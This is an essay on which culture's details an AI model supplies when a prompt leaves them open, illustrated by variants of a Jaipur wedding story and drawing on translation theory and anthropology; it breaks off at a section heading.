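# When an AI model should render another culture on its own terms and when on the user's

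## What choice does a model make when it depicts another culture?

People all over the world ask generative AI models to write stories, make pictures, answer questions and translate, often about places where they have never lived. Their requests rarely specify details such as names, food, clothes, laws, units and manners, so the model supplies them, which is called default-filling. Each detail may follow one of three cultures: the one the text or picture is about (the depicted culture), that of the person asking or their intended readers (the user's culture), or the one the model draws on when nothing in the prompt points elsewhere (the model's home culture, which in most studies is that of the United States). Translators and anthropologists debated versions of this problem long before generative AI existed.

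A user in Ohio might ask for a short story about a wedding in Jaipur, the capital of Rajasthan in north-west India, and give no other details. The request leaves open who is marrying, which religion and community the families belong to, how much money they have, whether the couple chose each other, the order of events, what the guests eat and who pays for it. It also leaves open whether the narrator has attended many such weddings or is seeing one for the first time, and whether temperatures are given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

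Here is an opening that takes its details from Jaipur:

> The baraat was forty minutes late and Meera's uncle had stopped hiding his annoyance. The band was still somewhere beyond the petrol pump. Her mother checked the aarti tray again and told the boys not to touch the kachoris until the groom's side had eaten.

The same lines, with details from Ohio:

> The groom's family was forty minutes late, and Meera's uncle had stopped hiding his annoyance. Their cars were still somewhere out past the gas station. Her mother counted the plates on the cookie table again and told the boys to keep their hands off the pop until everybody had sat down.

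And with the details of a wedding in an American film, set nowhere in particular:

> The groom was forty minutes late, and Meera's uncle had stopped hiding his annoyance. The limo was still somewhere past the gas station. Her maid of honor checked the bouquet again and told the ring bearer to keep his hands off the cake until after the vows.

These are caricatures, invented to separate the possibilities, and a real output is more likely to mix them. "Choice" is a loose word here, since nobody deliberates over whether a story has a gas station or a petrol pump. But a developer (through training) or a user (through the prompt) could have changed which one appears.

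### Why three cultures and not two

The Ohio opening and the film opening are hard to tell apart. Apart from the pop and the cookie table, little in the Ohio opening is specific to Ohio. An American user's culture is nearly the same as the model's home culture, so it is easy to mistake the model's choice for one between only the depicted people's terms and the user's.

The temptation disappears if the same request comes from Madurai, at the other end of India, where a wedding meal might arrive on banana leaves. If Meera still has a maid of honor and the groom still comes by limo, the story reflects neither the place it depicts nor the person who asked for it. Such users are not unusual. India now has the most weekly ChatGPT users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (Southern,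 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that most active users on consumer plans write in languages other than English.

Many studies find American details in models' output, but this doesn't show that the models are serving their users. When the user is American or unspecified, a model that adapts to its user would produce the same text as one that defaults to American culture. Researchers can tell the two apart only by keeping the request fixed and changing who makes it, or by studying users who are not American. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) cites a controlled study of writers in India and the United States, in which AI suggestions shifted the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles.

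The distinction also limits the argument that readers deserve what they already know. That argument justifies the limo for readers in Ohio, but not for readers in Madurai.

### The layers of a rendering

A story can combine elements from different cultures. At least four can vary separately: the content of the scene, the narrator's stance, the amount of explanation, and the writing conventions.

Content covers the people, objects, rites and events, and it accounts for most of the difference between the openings above. Conventions include units, spelling and idiom. If the Jaipur opening used the term "gas station", the wedding would still be a Jaipur wedding, written in American English. A reader in Ohio would presumably welcome Fahrenheit but might well object to the maid of honor.

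A gloss explains a culture-specific item, meaning a word or thing with no ready equivalent in the reader's own culture, to readers who do not know it. "The baraat, the procession that brings the groom, was forty minutes late" keeps the earlier content and adds one gloss. (The aarti tray holds the lamp with which the bride's mother welcomes the groom, and kachoris are stuffed fried pastries.) A reader in Jaipur would likewise want to know that around Youngstown, Ohio, relatives bake cookies by the hundred and bring them to the wedding.

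Stance is whether a text is written from the viewpoint of someone who belongs to the depicted culture or someone observing it. "Our side was ready by six, for once" is written as an insider, while "Indian weddings, she was learning, never start on time" is written as an outsider, though the facts may be identical. *InsideOut* (2025) defines insider-outsider bias as an unfair tendency to adopt certain cultures' perspectives by default. By that definition, a model is biased if it defaults to an insider's voice for Ohio and an outsider's for Jaipur, but an outsider's voice is not a fault in itself.

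*Not What, But How* (2026) gives human checkers three signs of an insider's stance: "we" where an outsider would write "they", nuance where an outsider would show surface knowledge, and no attempt to reinforce a Western narrative. These criteria suit a chatbot's reply to somebody's post better than they suit fiction, because a third-person narrator calls everyone "they", and the criterion about Western narratives concerns what a text asserts more than the perspective it is written from. Explaining local customs isn't a reliable sign of an outsider either. People in Jaipur don't explain a baraat (a groom's wedding procession) to their neighbours, but a narrator from Jaipur writing for readers in Ohio may explain customs on every page and still be an insider.

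Each layer of a story can be chosen separately, so a single story can combine what translators call domestication (rewriting foreign material to fit what readers already know) and foreignization (keeping it noticeably foreign, so that readers must adapt to it). For example, a story can coherently combine Jaipur content, an insider's voice, a few glosses and American spelling. The question of whether the model should render Jaipur "on its own terms" may therefore have a different answer for each layer.

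### Why a model always has a default

A user could leave the model fewer choices by specifying more, but specifying everything would amount to writing the story. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define underspecification in prompts as leaving out essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible.

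A language model writes by computing a probability for every candidate for the next word, or piece of a word, and then picking one. In pretraining, its developers adjust it on an enormous body of text until it predicts well what comes next. In instruction tuning, they train it further on requests paired with good answers, and they often then train it on people's ratings of its own answers. After "the bride wore", the words "red" and "white" each have some probability, even if nobody has said where the bride is from. Those probabilities depend on what the training text contained and what the tuning rewarded, so any wedding the model describes will reflect some culture.

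People also fill gaps in what they read with assumptions from their own culture. *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* (Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues, 1981) describes a 1979 experiment in which Steffensen, Joag-dev and Anderson had Indian and American readers read one passage about a typical Indian wedding and one about a typical American wedding. Both groups read their own culture's passage faster and remembered more of it. When they recalled the foreign passage, they distorted it more, in ways that reflected their own culture. Models do much the same, except that they draw on their training rather than on life in a particular place, and that training need not resemble the life of anyone in the conversation.

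Yang and colleagues tested how well models guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers, describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's list. In 41.1% of cases, the model satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions and 70.7% for requirements about format. They think the format figure is probably higher because developers build such habits in after pretraining. Cultural details look more like the conditional kind, since the right wedding dish depends on who is marrying and who is reading, though the experiment did not test that. Between two 2024 versions, OpenAI's GPT-4o also became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text unasked, so a cultural default measured in one version may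 not hold in the next.

The user may not notice that the request left a gap, either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) studied programming tasks with incomplete descriptions, sampling ten programs per task. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the ten programs were indistinguishable in behaviour for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and test set. Stories vary more than programs do, at least on the surface, but a user who asks ten times for the Jaipur wedding and gets ten rich Hindu families has no hint that the request left religion and money open.

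### What "culture" stands for, and what a country hides

Hershcovich and colleagues describe culture as "learned, shared, and contested patterns of meaning and practice". That description is reasonable, but such patterns can't be counted, so researchers use proxies, measurable things that stand in for culture. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture; most used a region, a language or both as a proxy. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 375 papers and concluded that builders of cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies than on established social science frameworks.

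Language doesn't help much with the Jaipur story because the request is in English, which people in both Ohio and Jaipur write. Even when language does distinguish between cultures, it tends to represent the culture of its most prominent speakers. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) uses language as a proxy for a "dominant culture" but acknowledges that French output from France gets more attention than French output from Senegal. When a request names a place, country is usually the proxy, because value surveys are sorted by country and nationality lets researchers cover many groups with little effort. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) found that 36% of 57 papers used country this way, and many of them listed it among their own limitations.

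The label "India" leaves out most of what the Jaipur story needs. It leaves open whether the family is Hindu, Muslim or Jain, and whether the reception fills a palace hotel or a lane with a rented awning. A Muslim couple's nikah, with its marriage contract, is a different scene from a Hindu couple's walk round the fire. The model cannot even pick a neutral surname, since Rathore suggests a Rajput family and Agarwal a merchant one. Adilazuarda and colleagues point out that research on models has largely overlooked caste because its list of categories comes from Western debates about diversity. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 cultural benchmarks and likewise counts the treatment of countries as cultures among six recurring faults.

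The user's culture is no simpler to define. Reynolds and colleagues gave 186 American eighth-graders a letter about a noisy scene in a school lunch line. Black pupils more often interpreted the scene as ritual insults and white pupils more often as a fight, though many black pupils also saw a fight. Sorting these pupils by country would put them all under "United States". The user in Ohio may also have grandparents in Jaipur. The Caravan's *Just Married* describes Indian-American weddings that combine customs from several regions of India with those of other American groups. For some users, then, the depicted culture overlaps with their own, and a wedding scene could include both a cookie table and kachoris.

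Using smaller regions would not remove the difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "pop". Saying it marks a speaker as Midwestern, but the belief that Midwesterners say it is a separate piece of cultural knowledge and can circulate as a stereotype. They argue that systems that mine online discussion for cultural facts mainly collect such beliefs. The Ohio opening above has the same weakness, because it consists of things people say about Ohio. Proxies can still be useful, and *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) sensibly treats them as partial views of a culture. But even a model that is accurate about India in general may depict the family inaccurately.

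### What writers got when they left characters undescribed

Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fabula*, report how a model filled in character details that professionals had left open. In three-hour sessions, 25 writers tried Fabula, a Google DeepMind app for planning and drafting scripts, which then ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A British playwright who had deliberately not indicated who the characters were found that they came out "white and middle class". A Canadian professor of performance design avoided describing a character and used gender-neutral terms, but the app kept steering toward "a 40 something white male". The developers had kept Western examples out of the app's prompts to avoid reinforcing such biases.

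The researchers recruited the people who made these remarks largely through personal networks, and many were based in Britain. The remarks don't measure how common such experiences are, and the app has since moved to newer models. The problem of the three cultures also applies. A white, middle-class character is as ordinary a default on the British stage as on American television, so we cannot tell from the playwright's complaint whether the model was following its home culture or the user's. The complaint does show a default in race and class, which a check on the characters' nationality would have missed.

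A comedian and playwright with ties to Kazakhstan and the UK reported that the app, when asked to make a character Muslim, supplied "a generic Muslim name" and changed nothing else in the story. The writer also wanted an older woman as sassy as the Central Asian women the writer knew, but the app kept making her bland. The writer belonged to the culture depicted, or nearly did, yet by this account the app rendered the character on neither the culture's terms nor the user's.

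## What does translation theory say about keeping or removing the foreign?

Translators have argued for at least two centuries about how foreign a translated book should feel, a choice between domestication and foreignization. *Introducing Translation Studies* (Munday, 2016) describes foreignization as a style that makes readers notice both the cultural difference and the translator's presence.

Unlike a translator, a model that writes a story about a wedding in Jaipur has no original to work from. Arguments about loyalty to an author therefore apply weakly, if at all, when the model fills in details the user left open, such as what an uncle is annoyed about. Arguments about what readers can follow, and about which culture gains when foreign elements are removed, apply much better, and they make up most of the dispute in translation theory.

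### Schleiermacher's two paths

In his Berlin lecture of June 1813, *On the Different Methods of Translating*, the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher gave the dispute the form it still has. He first sets aside commerce, where an interpreter can translate well enough because the goods and facts under discussion fix what the words mean. He thinks philosophy and poetry are harder to translate, because authors think in and through their own language, and no two languages divide up the world in quite the same way.

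People get around this difficulty in two ways, neither of which Schleiermacher counts as translation. Paraphrase keeps the content by adding qualifications until the sense is roughly right, but it loses the impression the original made. In imitation, the writer gives up on matching the parts and makes a new work from local materials, hoping it will affect its readers as the original affected its own. The Ohio version of Meera's wedding is much like an imitation, with cookies in place of kachoris. Schleiermacher has nothing against a good imitation, but he thinks its readers have not encountered the original author.

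For translation proper, he allows two methods: the translator can bring the reader to the author or bring the author to the reader. By the first method, a German version of the Roman historian Tacitus succeeds if it reads like the translation Tacitus would have made himself, had he learned German as well as the translator learned Latin. By the second, it succeeds if it reads as if Tacitus had been a German writing in German.

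Schleiermacher prefers the first path, mainly because he thinks the second is impossible. To know how a German Tacitus would have written, a translator would have to remove from the work everything Tacitus owed to a life in Latin, which might leave nothing of Tacitus, and then add everything a life in German would have given him. This argument assumes that language strongly shapes thought. If its influence is weaker, the second path involves a lot of guesswork but still has a coherent goal.

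He also insists that translators choose one path and keep to it, because author and reader will probably fail to meet if the translator switches. In his example, a translator of comedy who makes a foreign playwright talk like a German soon reaches jokes and customs with no German counterpart, and has to cut them or invent substitutes. The result throws the reader "back and forth like a ball" between two worlds.

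He is right about some mixtures. If a groom arrives in a baraat and a maid of honor greets him with the aarti tray, most readers will wonder where the wedding is set, unless the families live somewhere like New Jersey, where the customs may well mix. But a Jaipur wedding described in American spelling doesn't confuse readers, because they can tell that the spelling isn't part of the wedding. The ban on mixing seems sound for details within the story, but much less so for combining those details with the language conventions of the reader.

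Schleiermacher admits that his preferred method is unpleasant for translators, who must let their language look stiff and put up with experts who joke that they can follow the German only by remembering the Greek. He says the method also requires readers who already want foreign works and a language that is flexible enough. Where the educated public has little experience of foreign languages, he advises against it. Free imitations should come first, to awaken a taste for the foreign, and paraphrases can prepare a more general understanding. Although Schleiermacher is the classic defender of foreignization, he makes the choice depend on the readers and expects it to change as they learn.

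In an essay reprinted in *The Translation Studies Reader* (Venuti, 2012), the Belgian scholar André Lefevere compares three English versions of *Mother Courage*, Bertolt Brecht's play about a woman who lives by trading with armies. H. R. Hays, who translated it in 1941, played down its pacifism and redivided it into acts. Eric Bentley turned a plain song about a regiment leaving town into verses about spring love and the coming of December. Ralph Manheim's later version stays closer to Brecht. Lefevere thinks Manheim could be faithful because the other two had already won Brecht an audience. He thinks a faithful version would probably have failed at the start, and cites a disastrous 1936 production of another Brecht play, *The Mother*. His explanation is plausible, but it rests on one playwright, and nobody can test how Manheim's version would have fared if it had come first.

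### Nida and equal effect

Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked with Bible translators, judged a translation by its effect on readers. He distinguished formal equivalence, which keeps the form and wording of the original, from dynamic equivalence, which uses language natural to the new readers and aims to affect them as the original affected its first readers.

Nida's examples in Venuti's anthology include the biblical phrase "gird up the loins of your mind". The image comes from men who tucked up their long robes before working or running. Nida warns that a reader who has never worn such a robe may take the phrase as an order to put a belt around the hips of one's thoughts. He suggests "get ready in your thinking", which keeps the instruction but drops the image of the robe. Nida accepts this loss, writing that "one cannot have his formal cake and eat it dynamically too."

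Dynamic equivalence does not always remove the foreign. Nida points out that many of the New Testament's messages were meant for members of a congregation, who could be expected to know terms such as "Maranatha" (Aramaic for "our Lord, come"). A translator can keep such words for readers in the same position. Nida was answering Bible translators who often argued that, because the New Testament is in everyday Greek, a translation should be written for the man in the street. He also admits that a translation cannot reproduce some effects. For example, the Greek word translated as "humble" was an insult that early Christians, many of them poor, adopted as the name of a virtue, and no English word has that history.

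Schleiermacher had described imitation in nearly the same way, as preserving the reader's reaction by sacrificing the work. Nida has a good answer when the text carries a message. The apostle wanted his readers to get ready, and they can do that without picturing the robe. But a story about a wedding in Jaipur has no message that can be separated from Jaipur.

The standard of equal effect also doesn't specify which effect should be equal. A reader in Jaipur feels some amusement at the late baraat and also some recognition, having waited around for a groom before. A good writer can make a reader in Ohio feel the amusement. To create the same recognition, the writer would have to describe the kind of wedding people in Ohio attend, and the story would no longer depict Jaipur. Nida says that we can't always be sure how the first audience responded, and a story that a model has just made up never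 had a first audience.

### Venuti's case against fluency

Lawrence Venuti, an American theorist who translates from Italian, thinks translators should not aim for naturalness. In *Genealogies of Translation Theory* (1991), he says that editors, reviewers and readers praise a translation when it reads as though nobody had translated it. Translators get this effect by using current idiom and smooth syntax, which hides their own work. Venuti blames this invisibility for much of translators' low standing and poor pay.

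He cares more about the harm to the reader and the foreign culture. Any translation is an interpretation, because the translator picks one meaning among several and expresses it in the receiving culture's terms. A fluent translation hides this, so readers believe they are reading the foreign author directly when they are reading someone's interpretation, adjusted to the readers' own values. The taste for fluency also affects which books get translated, since publishers favour those that read fluently in translation.

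Publishers translate many books out of English and few into it, so English readers seldom encounter foreign writing, and what they do encounter has come to resemble writing in English. Domestication into English therefore strengthens an already dominant culture. Venuti recommends resisting this with translations that depart from the style English readers expect.

Venuti's case for keeping the foreign depends on which language has more power. He objects to what fluency does in a hegemonic language, above all English, but he does not hold that strangeness is good in itself or that every language should take in as much of it as possible. The anthropologist Talal Asad makes a related argument about translation between unequal languages. Venuti is quite hard on Schleiermacher for this reason. Schleiermacher's 1813 lecture was part of a campaign against French influence in Prussia, served a small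 educated class, and ended with the hope that German would gather the treasures of world literature for everyone else to enjoy. Venuti wants to keep the method and reject those purposes. He concedes that a resistant translation can also be "imperialistic abroad", because translators may use a foreign text to advance a cause at home.

Venuti also denies that foreignization lets the foreign through untouched. He illustrates this with a phrase from Schleiermacher's lecture. Lefevere's English translation describes the language of a good translation as "bent toward a foreign likeness", which is ordinary English. Venuti's alternative, "toward a foreign likeness bent", follows the German word order, but it sounds foreign because it reminds English readers of older English verse. Translators have only the receiving language to work with, including its dialects, archaisms and neglected styles. What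 readers take for the foreign is "always an interpretation made by the translator".

Counting foreign words therefore doesn't measure foreignization in Venuti's sense. Suppose readers of English already expect an Indian wedding to have elephants, marigolds and some Hindi. A story that supplies all of these only repeats their own culture's idea of India. A sentence in which Meera's uncle loses his temper near a petrol pump might challenge that idea more, even without any Hindi. Whether a detail foreignizes depends on what its readers take for granted, which is one reason exoticism can look like respect for the foreign.

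### Does fluency do the damage?

The Australian scholar Anthony Pym has questioned Venuti's reasoning about the effects of foreignizing translation. *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge* (Pym 1995) points out that Schleiermacher recommended the method to strengthen German, while Venuti recommends it in the hope of making English less dominant. Pym adds that Hitler prohibited domesticating translation, partly for the sake of German culture. Since foreignizing translation has been favored for such different purposes, it has no inherent politics.

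Venuti's own evidence also weakens the case against fluency. He says that it dominates translation into French as much as into English, so it can't by itself explain why English is the stronger language. The small share of translations in English-language publishing could have other causes, such as the large number of books already written in English.

Venuti can reply that he never claimed foreign forms have a fixed effect. They may build up a language that is still developing and unsettle one that is complacent, so the same method could have strengthened German in 1813 and loosened English now. This reply is coherent, but it is a prediction about what happens to cultures, and Venuti supports it with examples of translators who worked this way, some of them feminists who challenged how the receiving culture pictures authors and translators. Pym asks for sales figures. He suspects that the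 harder a translation is to read, the less it changes anything. He gives the example of European film-makers, who complain when American distributors subtitle their films. Subtitles preserve the foreign voices but turn the films into products for an elite, and the film-makers would rather have their films dubbed to reach a wider audience.

### People who live in between

Pym also objects to an assumption that all sides share, which is that the author is in one place, the reader is in another, and a translation moves one toward the other. Schleiermacher says that people must belong to one language or the other, or else hang unhappily in between. His word for the offspring of mixture, *Blendlinge*, can mean mongrels or half-breeds, and Pym, as the father of a daughter of mixed descent, takes it up with some affection. Translators themselves often live in between, so a theory with only two sides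 leaves them out. The translators of twelfth-century Toledo, who brought Arabic learning into Latin Europe, included Jews, converts from Judaism, Arabic-speaking Christians and travelling Italians.

Schleiermacher's two paths also do not account for some readers. Suppose the user in Ohio has grandparents in Jaipur. She has known the word "baraat" since childhood, and a gloss on it may annoy her, but she may have no idea what the women of the family sing the night before. Neither path suits her, because the author's culture is already partly her own.

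A common fix is to treat domestication and foreignization as the ends of a scale. That helps with texts, which can be more or less foreign, but less with this reader, who needs the scale set in one place for food and in another for songs. Venuti's later work complicates the distinction further by approving of domestication into a minority language. Pym, in *Venuti's scandals*, complains that the two terms have moved away from translation and become opinions about the world's cultures. He also jabs at Venuti for defending non-standard language in perfectly standard academic English, and he has a point, because Venuti wrote fluently when he wanted to persuade people.

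### Elites, handkerchiefs and technical manuals

The American theorist Douglas Robinson, whose criticisms Milton collects in *Make Me Macho. Make Me Gaucho, Make Me Skinny*, raises a different objection. He says that for most of history, the people who favoured foreignizing translation were aristocrats and the upper middle class, who used its difficulty to keep sacred and classical texts away from everyone else. Venuti wants to use foreignizing translation for grass-roots dissent, but Robinson doubts that a method long used to exclude people will serve that purpose.

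Venuti anticipated the charge of elitism. He replies that the elitism lay in Schleiermacher's aims, and that translators today use foreignizing methods for feminist ends or could use them against the unequal exchange between rich and poor countries. This seems to be only a partial answer, because few people may finish a book even if its aims are democratic.

Robinson also notes that Venuti never connects his theory with technical translation, though clients control translators more tightly there than anywhere else. This omission matters because a medicine leaflet written in deliberately foreign-sounding syntax could hurt someone. Venuti's defenders could limit his claim to texts whose style matters, much as Schleiermacher left commerce to interpreters, but it would then offer little guidance on recipes, travel directions or tenancy law.

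His most awkward example is the Spanish idiom "el mundo es un pañuelo", which means "it's a small world" but literally translates as "the world is a handkerchief". The literal translation makes a Spanish speaker's ordinary remark sound quaint or even childish, which invites the condescension that foreignization was meant to prevent. Venuti could answer that he never asked for word-for-word translation, and that a good translator would use the English equivalent here and make the reader notice the foreign elsewhere. He would be right, but then nobody can apply "keep the foreign" without judging each case.

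### When the source is the stronger culture

Venuti writes mainly about translation into English. A translator who puts an American novel into Persian or Chinese and keeps the brand names, the idioms and the high-school prom is foreignizing in the plain sense, because readers must move toward the text. But these readers already get a good deal of America from films and advertising, so by Venuti's own reasoning, domestication might be the resistant choice here. Scholars in China and Iran have nonetheless widely adopted his two terms, often using them as neutral names for techniques, without the political argument. The limo at a wedding in a story for a reader in Madurai raises the same difficulty, because it is foreign to her but nobody would call it resistance.

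Foreign forms from a stronger culture can still serve a weaker one that wants them. Around 1930 the Chinese writer Lu Xun defended what he called hard translation, which kept foreign sentence structures even where they read badly, because he thought written Chinese needed the precision. Schleiermacher gave a similar reason. So whether to keep foreign forms depends on what the receiving culture is trying to do, as well as on which culture is stronger.

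Some writers from less powerful literatures have themselves asked for domestication. The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges worked with his American translators and, according to Milton, kept urging them to depart from his text and use short Anglo-Saxon words, when they wanted to preserve his Latinate Spanish. He also preferred the freely reworked French and English versions of the *Thousand and One Nights* to Enno Littmann's scrupulous German one. Milton links this to Borges's view that Argentines, at a distance from Europe, could handle European material without reverence. Earlier, the Brazilian novelist Machado de Assis had similarly translated Edgar Allan Poe's *The Raven* into Portuguese without trying to reproduce its special effects.

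Borges's case is unusual because he had known English from childhood, could check the translations, and had the right to alter his own books. He could not give translators permission to alter other Argentine writing. The Indian theorist Tejaswini Niranjana takes the opposite view and sees foreignizing translation as a way for a formerly colonized society to assert its independence. Robinson asks her how a translation that holds back from communicating could have that effect. Nobody can settle the choice by asking what "the" weaker culture prefers, since its writers disagree.

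### Letting the purpose decide

In the 1970s and 1980s, the German theorists Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer proposed that the purpose of each translation, rather than a general rule, should decide how the translator proceeds. Their skopos theory, named after the Greek word for an aim, reasons that translating is an action and that people act for a purpose. A translation's purpose may differ from the original's. A client's commission sets the task, and the translator, as the expert, can negotiate its terms. The translation must make sense to its readers in their situation. It should also relate to the original, but how closely depends on the purpose. Venuti's anthology includes one of Vermeer's essays on the theory.

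Suppose a family in Jaipur prints its wedding invitation in Hindi. A guest from Ohio needs a translation that says when to arrive and what to wear, and perhaps warns that the groom will arrive late. An immigration officer who wants proof of the marriage needs every name and date rendered exactly, with no advice. A museum might want to keep the invocation to the god Ganesha at the top, with a note on why it is there. All three translations can be correct, and it makes little sense to ask which one treats the foreign properly without considering what each is for.

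Skopos theory resolves the dispute in cases like these, where the people concerned agree on what the translation is for, but it helps much less where they disagree. Brecht wanted audiences to see how war and business sustain each other. The producers of *Mother Courage* on Broadway in 1963 also had to consider their budget. One critic suspected that they had cut songs because more than 24 minutes of music would have made the play a musical under union rules and required them to hire 24 musicians. An English text that suited Broadway served its purpose, but Venuti objects to letting such purposes govern translation. Skopos theory doesn't address his objection, because it applies only once somebody has chosen a purpose.

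Christiane Nord, a German scholar in the same tradition, saw the gap and added a duty of loyalty to the author and the readers as well as the client. Translators must not deceive any of them. This rules out some abuses, but it still gives no say to people the text depicts who are not its author, readers or client.

For the hard cases, skopos theory moves the dispute to who sets the purpose. That is harder to settle with a generative model. A prompt is a kind of commission, but the prompt for a short story about a wedding in Jaipur states no purpose. The user may want to amuse a cousin, finish a school assignment or submit to a magazine in Delhi. A human translator would ask which, whereas a model that begins writing without asking has guessed a purpose, and its developers shaped that guess through training.

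### What readers do with foreign words

Much of this argument rests on claims about readers that the theorists did not test. Nida expects unfamiliar idioms to mislead readers, Venuti expects estrangement to make them notice the foreign, and Robinson expects it to remind them of legal prose. Scammell and Bielsa (2022), in *Cross-cultural engagement through translated news*, showed actual readers two versions of the same reports.

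Scammell and Bielsa took four English-language Reuters reports about France's *banlieues*, poor districts on the edges of big cities where many immigrants live. Reuters usually calls them "suburbs". The foreignized version used the French word with a short explanation, and changed "riot police" to "CRS (riot police)". It also handled quotations differently. Scammell and Bielsa ruled out anything more extreme because news has to be clear.

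The readers were 24 native speakers of English in Britain, none with expertise in France, journalism or languages. They met in six groups of four between August 2013 and January 2014. Three groups discussed the original reports and three discussed the foreignized ones. Scammell and Bielsa counted how often the readers repeated the reports word for word and how often they paraphrased them.

| Groups | Word for word, original reports | Word for word, foreignized reports | Own words, original reports | Own words, foreignized reports |
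|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 63 | 28 | 3 | 4 |
| Set A | 37 | 23 | 8 | 11 |
| Set B | 50 | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 150 | 79 | 13 | 16 |

Readers of the foreignized reports relied on the wording about half as much as readers of the original reports did. Their discussions also needed less prompting, and some of them asked what life in the *banlieues* was like. One woman worked out that in France the trouble lies outside the city, whereas in England much of it is in the inner city. A reader of the original reports put air quotes round "poor suburbs", as if the phrase didn't quite work for her.

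Scammell and Bielsa call these findings tentative, with good reason. The difference in paraphrasing is tiny and reverses in one of the three sets. The groups also differed in ways other than what they read. In Set A, four pharmacists read the originals, while three family doctors and a sports development officer read the foreignized reports. The investigators had no direct measure of the readers' reading ability.

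As far as the discussions showed, the foreignized reports were no harder to read, which counts against the fear that any foreign word will put readers off. But nobody in any group mentioned that the reports involved translation. Venuti wants foreignization to make the translator visible, and this mild form did not. A more extreme style might, but it could also be harder to read, which the study was not designed to test.

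In the 1979 experiment, Indian and American readers both did worse with the passage about a wedding in the other group's culture, which suggests that unfamiliar content makes a text harder to read. Because the experiment compared passages about different weddings, it cannot show whether a few explanations would have closed the gap. Together with the results from the Reuters groups, it suggests that unfamiliar customs give readers more trouble than unfamiliar words, but the two studies differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

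The Reuters study also cannot separate the effect of keeping a foreign word from the effect of explaining it. The foreignized reports contained the French term and told readers that it meant high-rise residential areas on the outskirts. The originals had neither, and the English word "suburbs" suggests houses with hedges and driveways. A third version, with the explanation but no French, would have shown which of the two accounted for any difference in readers' responses. One participant's comment suggests that the explanation may have mattered more. She recalled that the report had used a technical term and explained it as something like "suburban ghettos", but she could not remember the term.

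## What does anthropology say about describing people on their own terms?

Like a model writing about a wedding in Jaipur, an anthropologist describing another people has no original text to translate. Anthropologists usually do fieldwork, living among the people they study for a year or more, and then write an ethnography, a long account of how those people live. *Metaphors and practices of translation in anglophone anthropology* (Gibb, 2023) recounts a BBC radio talk from the 1950s in which the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described the job as learning to think in another people's concepts and then translating "from one culture into another". Anthropologists have since disagreed about whether an outsider can do this, and some doubt that a culture has terms of its own.

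### Emic and etic

The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined the words "emic" and "etic" in the 1950s from "phonemic" and "phonetic". A phonetic description records the sounds people make, using categories that work for any language. A phonemic description records only the differences that speakers of one language use to tell words apart. English speakers release a small puff of air after the *p* in "pin" but not after the *p* in "spin", and hardly any of them notice. In Hindi the same puff changes the word, so *pal* means "moment" and *phal* means "fruit".

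Pike extended the distinction to behaviour in general. An etic description uses an observer's categories, which can apply anywhere, while an emic description uses the distinctions that matter to the people concerned. An observer can record, as an etic fact, that the groom's party arrived forty minutes after the time on the invitation. Whether the party was late is an emic question, because it depends on when people in Jaipur expect a baraat to come. Perhaps nobody expected it sooner, in which case Meera's uncle is annoyed about something else.

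Pike thought observers have to begin with etic categories, since they have no others yet, and revise them until they fit. He also thought an emic description could go beyond what insiders say. Few English speakers, for example, could state the rule about the puff of air, though they all follow it.

### Winks and cockfights

In *Thick Description*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz takes his best-known example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch and the other is signalling to a friend, but a camera would record the same movement. Geertz says the second movement is a wink because the boy makes it deliberately, to someone in particular, to convey a particular message, in a shared code, and without the rest of the company knowing. A third boy might contract his eyelid to make fun of the second. A thin description would report only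 that three boys contracted their eyelids, while a thick description would explain that one twitched, one winked and one mocked the wink.

Ryle and Geertz may not have meant quite the same thing by "thick description". Descombes argues in *A confusion of tongues* (2002) that Ryle's thick description is a thin one with adverbial information added, whereas Geertz thinks the anthropologist never has a thin description to start from, only competing interpretations. In Ryle's version, two observers can agree that an eyelid moved before they argue about whether it was a wink. This version seems to fit the wedding better, since everyone there can agree on the time even if they disagree about whether the delay was an insult.

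Geertz's prime example was the Balinese cockfight, where men bet more than they could comfortably lose. In Schmer-Galunder's retelling (*Culture in the Code*, 2026), the betting looks irrational as a way to make money but makes sense as a matter of allegiance and saving face.

Geertz also tried to explain how an outsider could grasp what anthropologists called "the native's point of view". Bronisław Malinowski had made this the aim of fieldwork, but his private diary turned out to be full of irritation at the people he lived among, so any understanding he had of them could hardly have come from special sympathy. Geertz answered that understanding requires moving back and forth between experience-near concepts, which people use effortlessly to describe their own lives, and experience-distant ones, which specialists use to analyse those lives. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and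 colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a gambler who talks about slot machines and hitting it big, where an AI researcher would talk about n-armed bandits and sparse rewards.

Meera's uncle might say that the delay touches the family's *izzat*, or honour. An anthropologist might write about status competition between families joined by marriage. A reader in Ohio would learn too little from the uncle's word alone, and the anthropologist's phrase would spoil the story. Geertz compared understanding another culture to getting a joke, which an outsider can do without becoming a local. This is surely right as far as it goes, because people do learn to get foreign jokes.

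### Said and Fabian on who gets described

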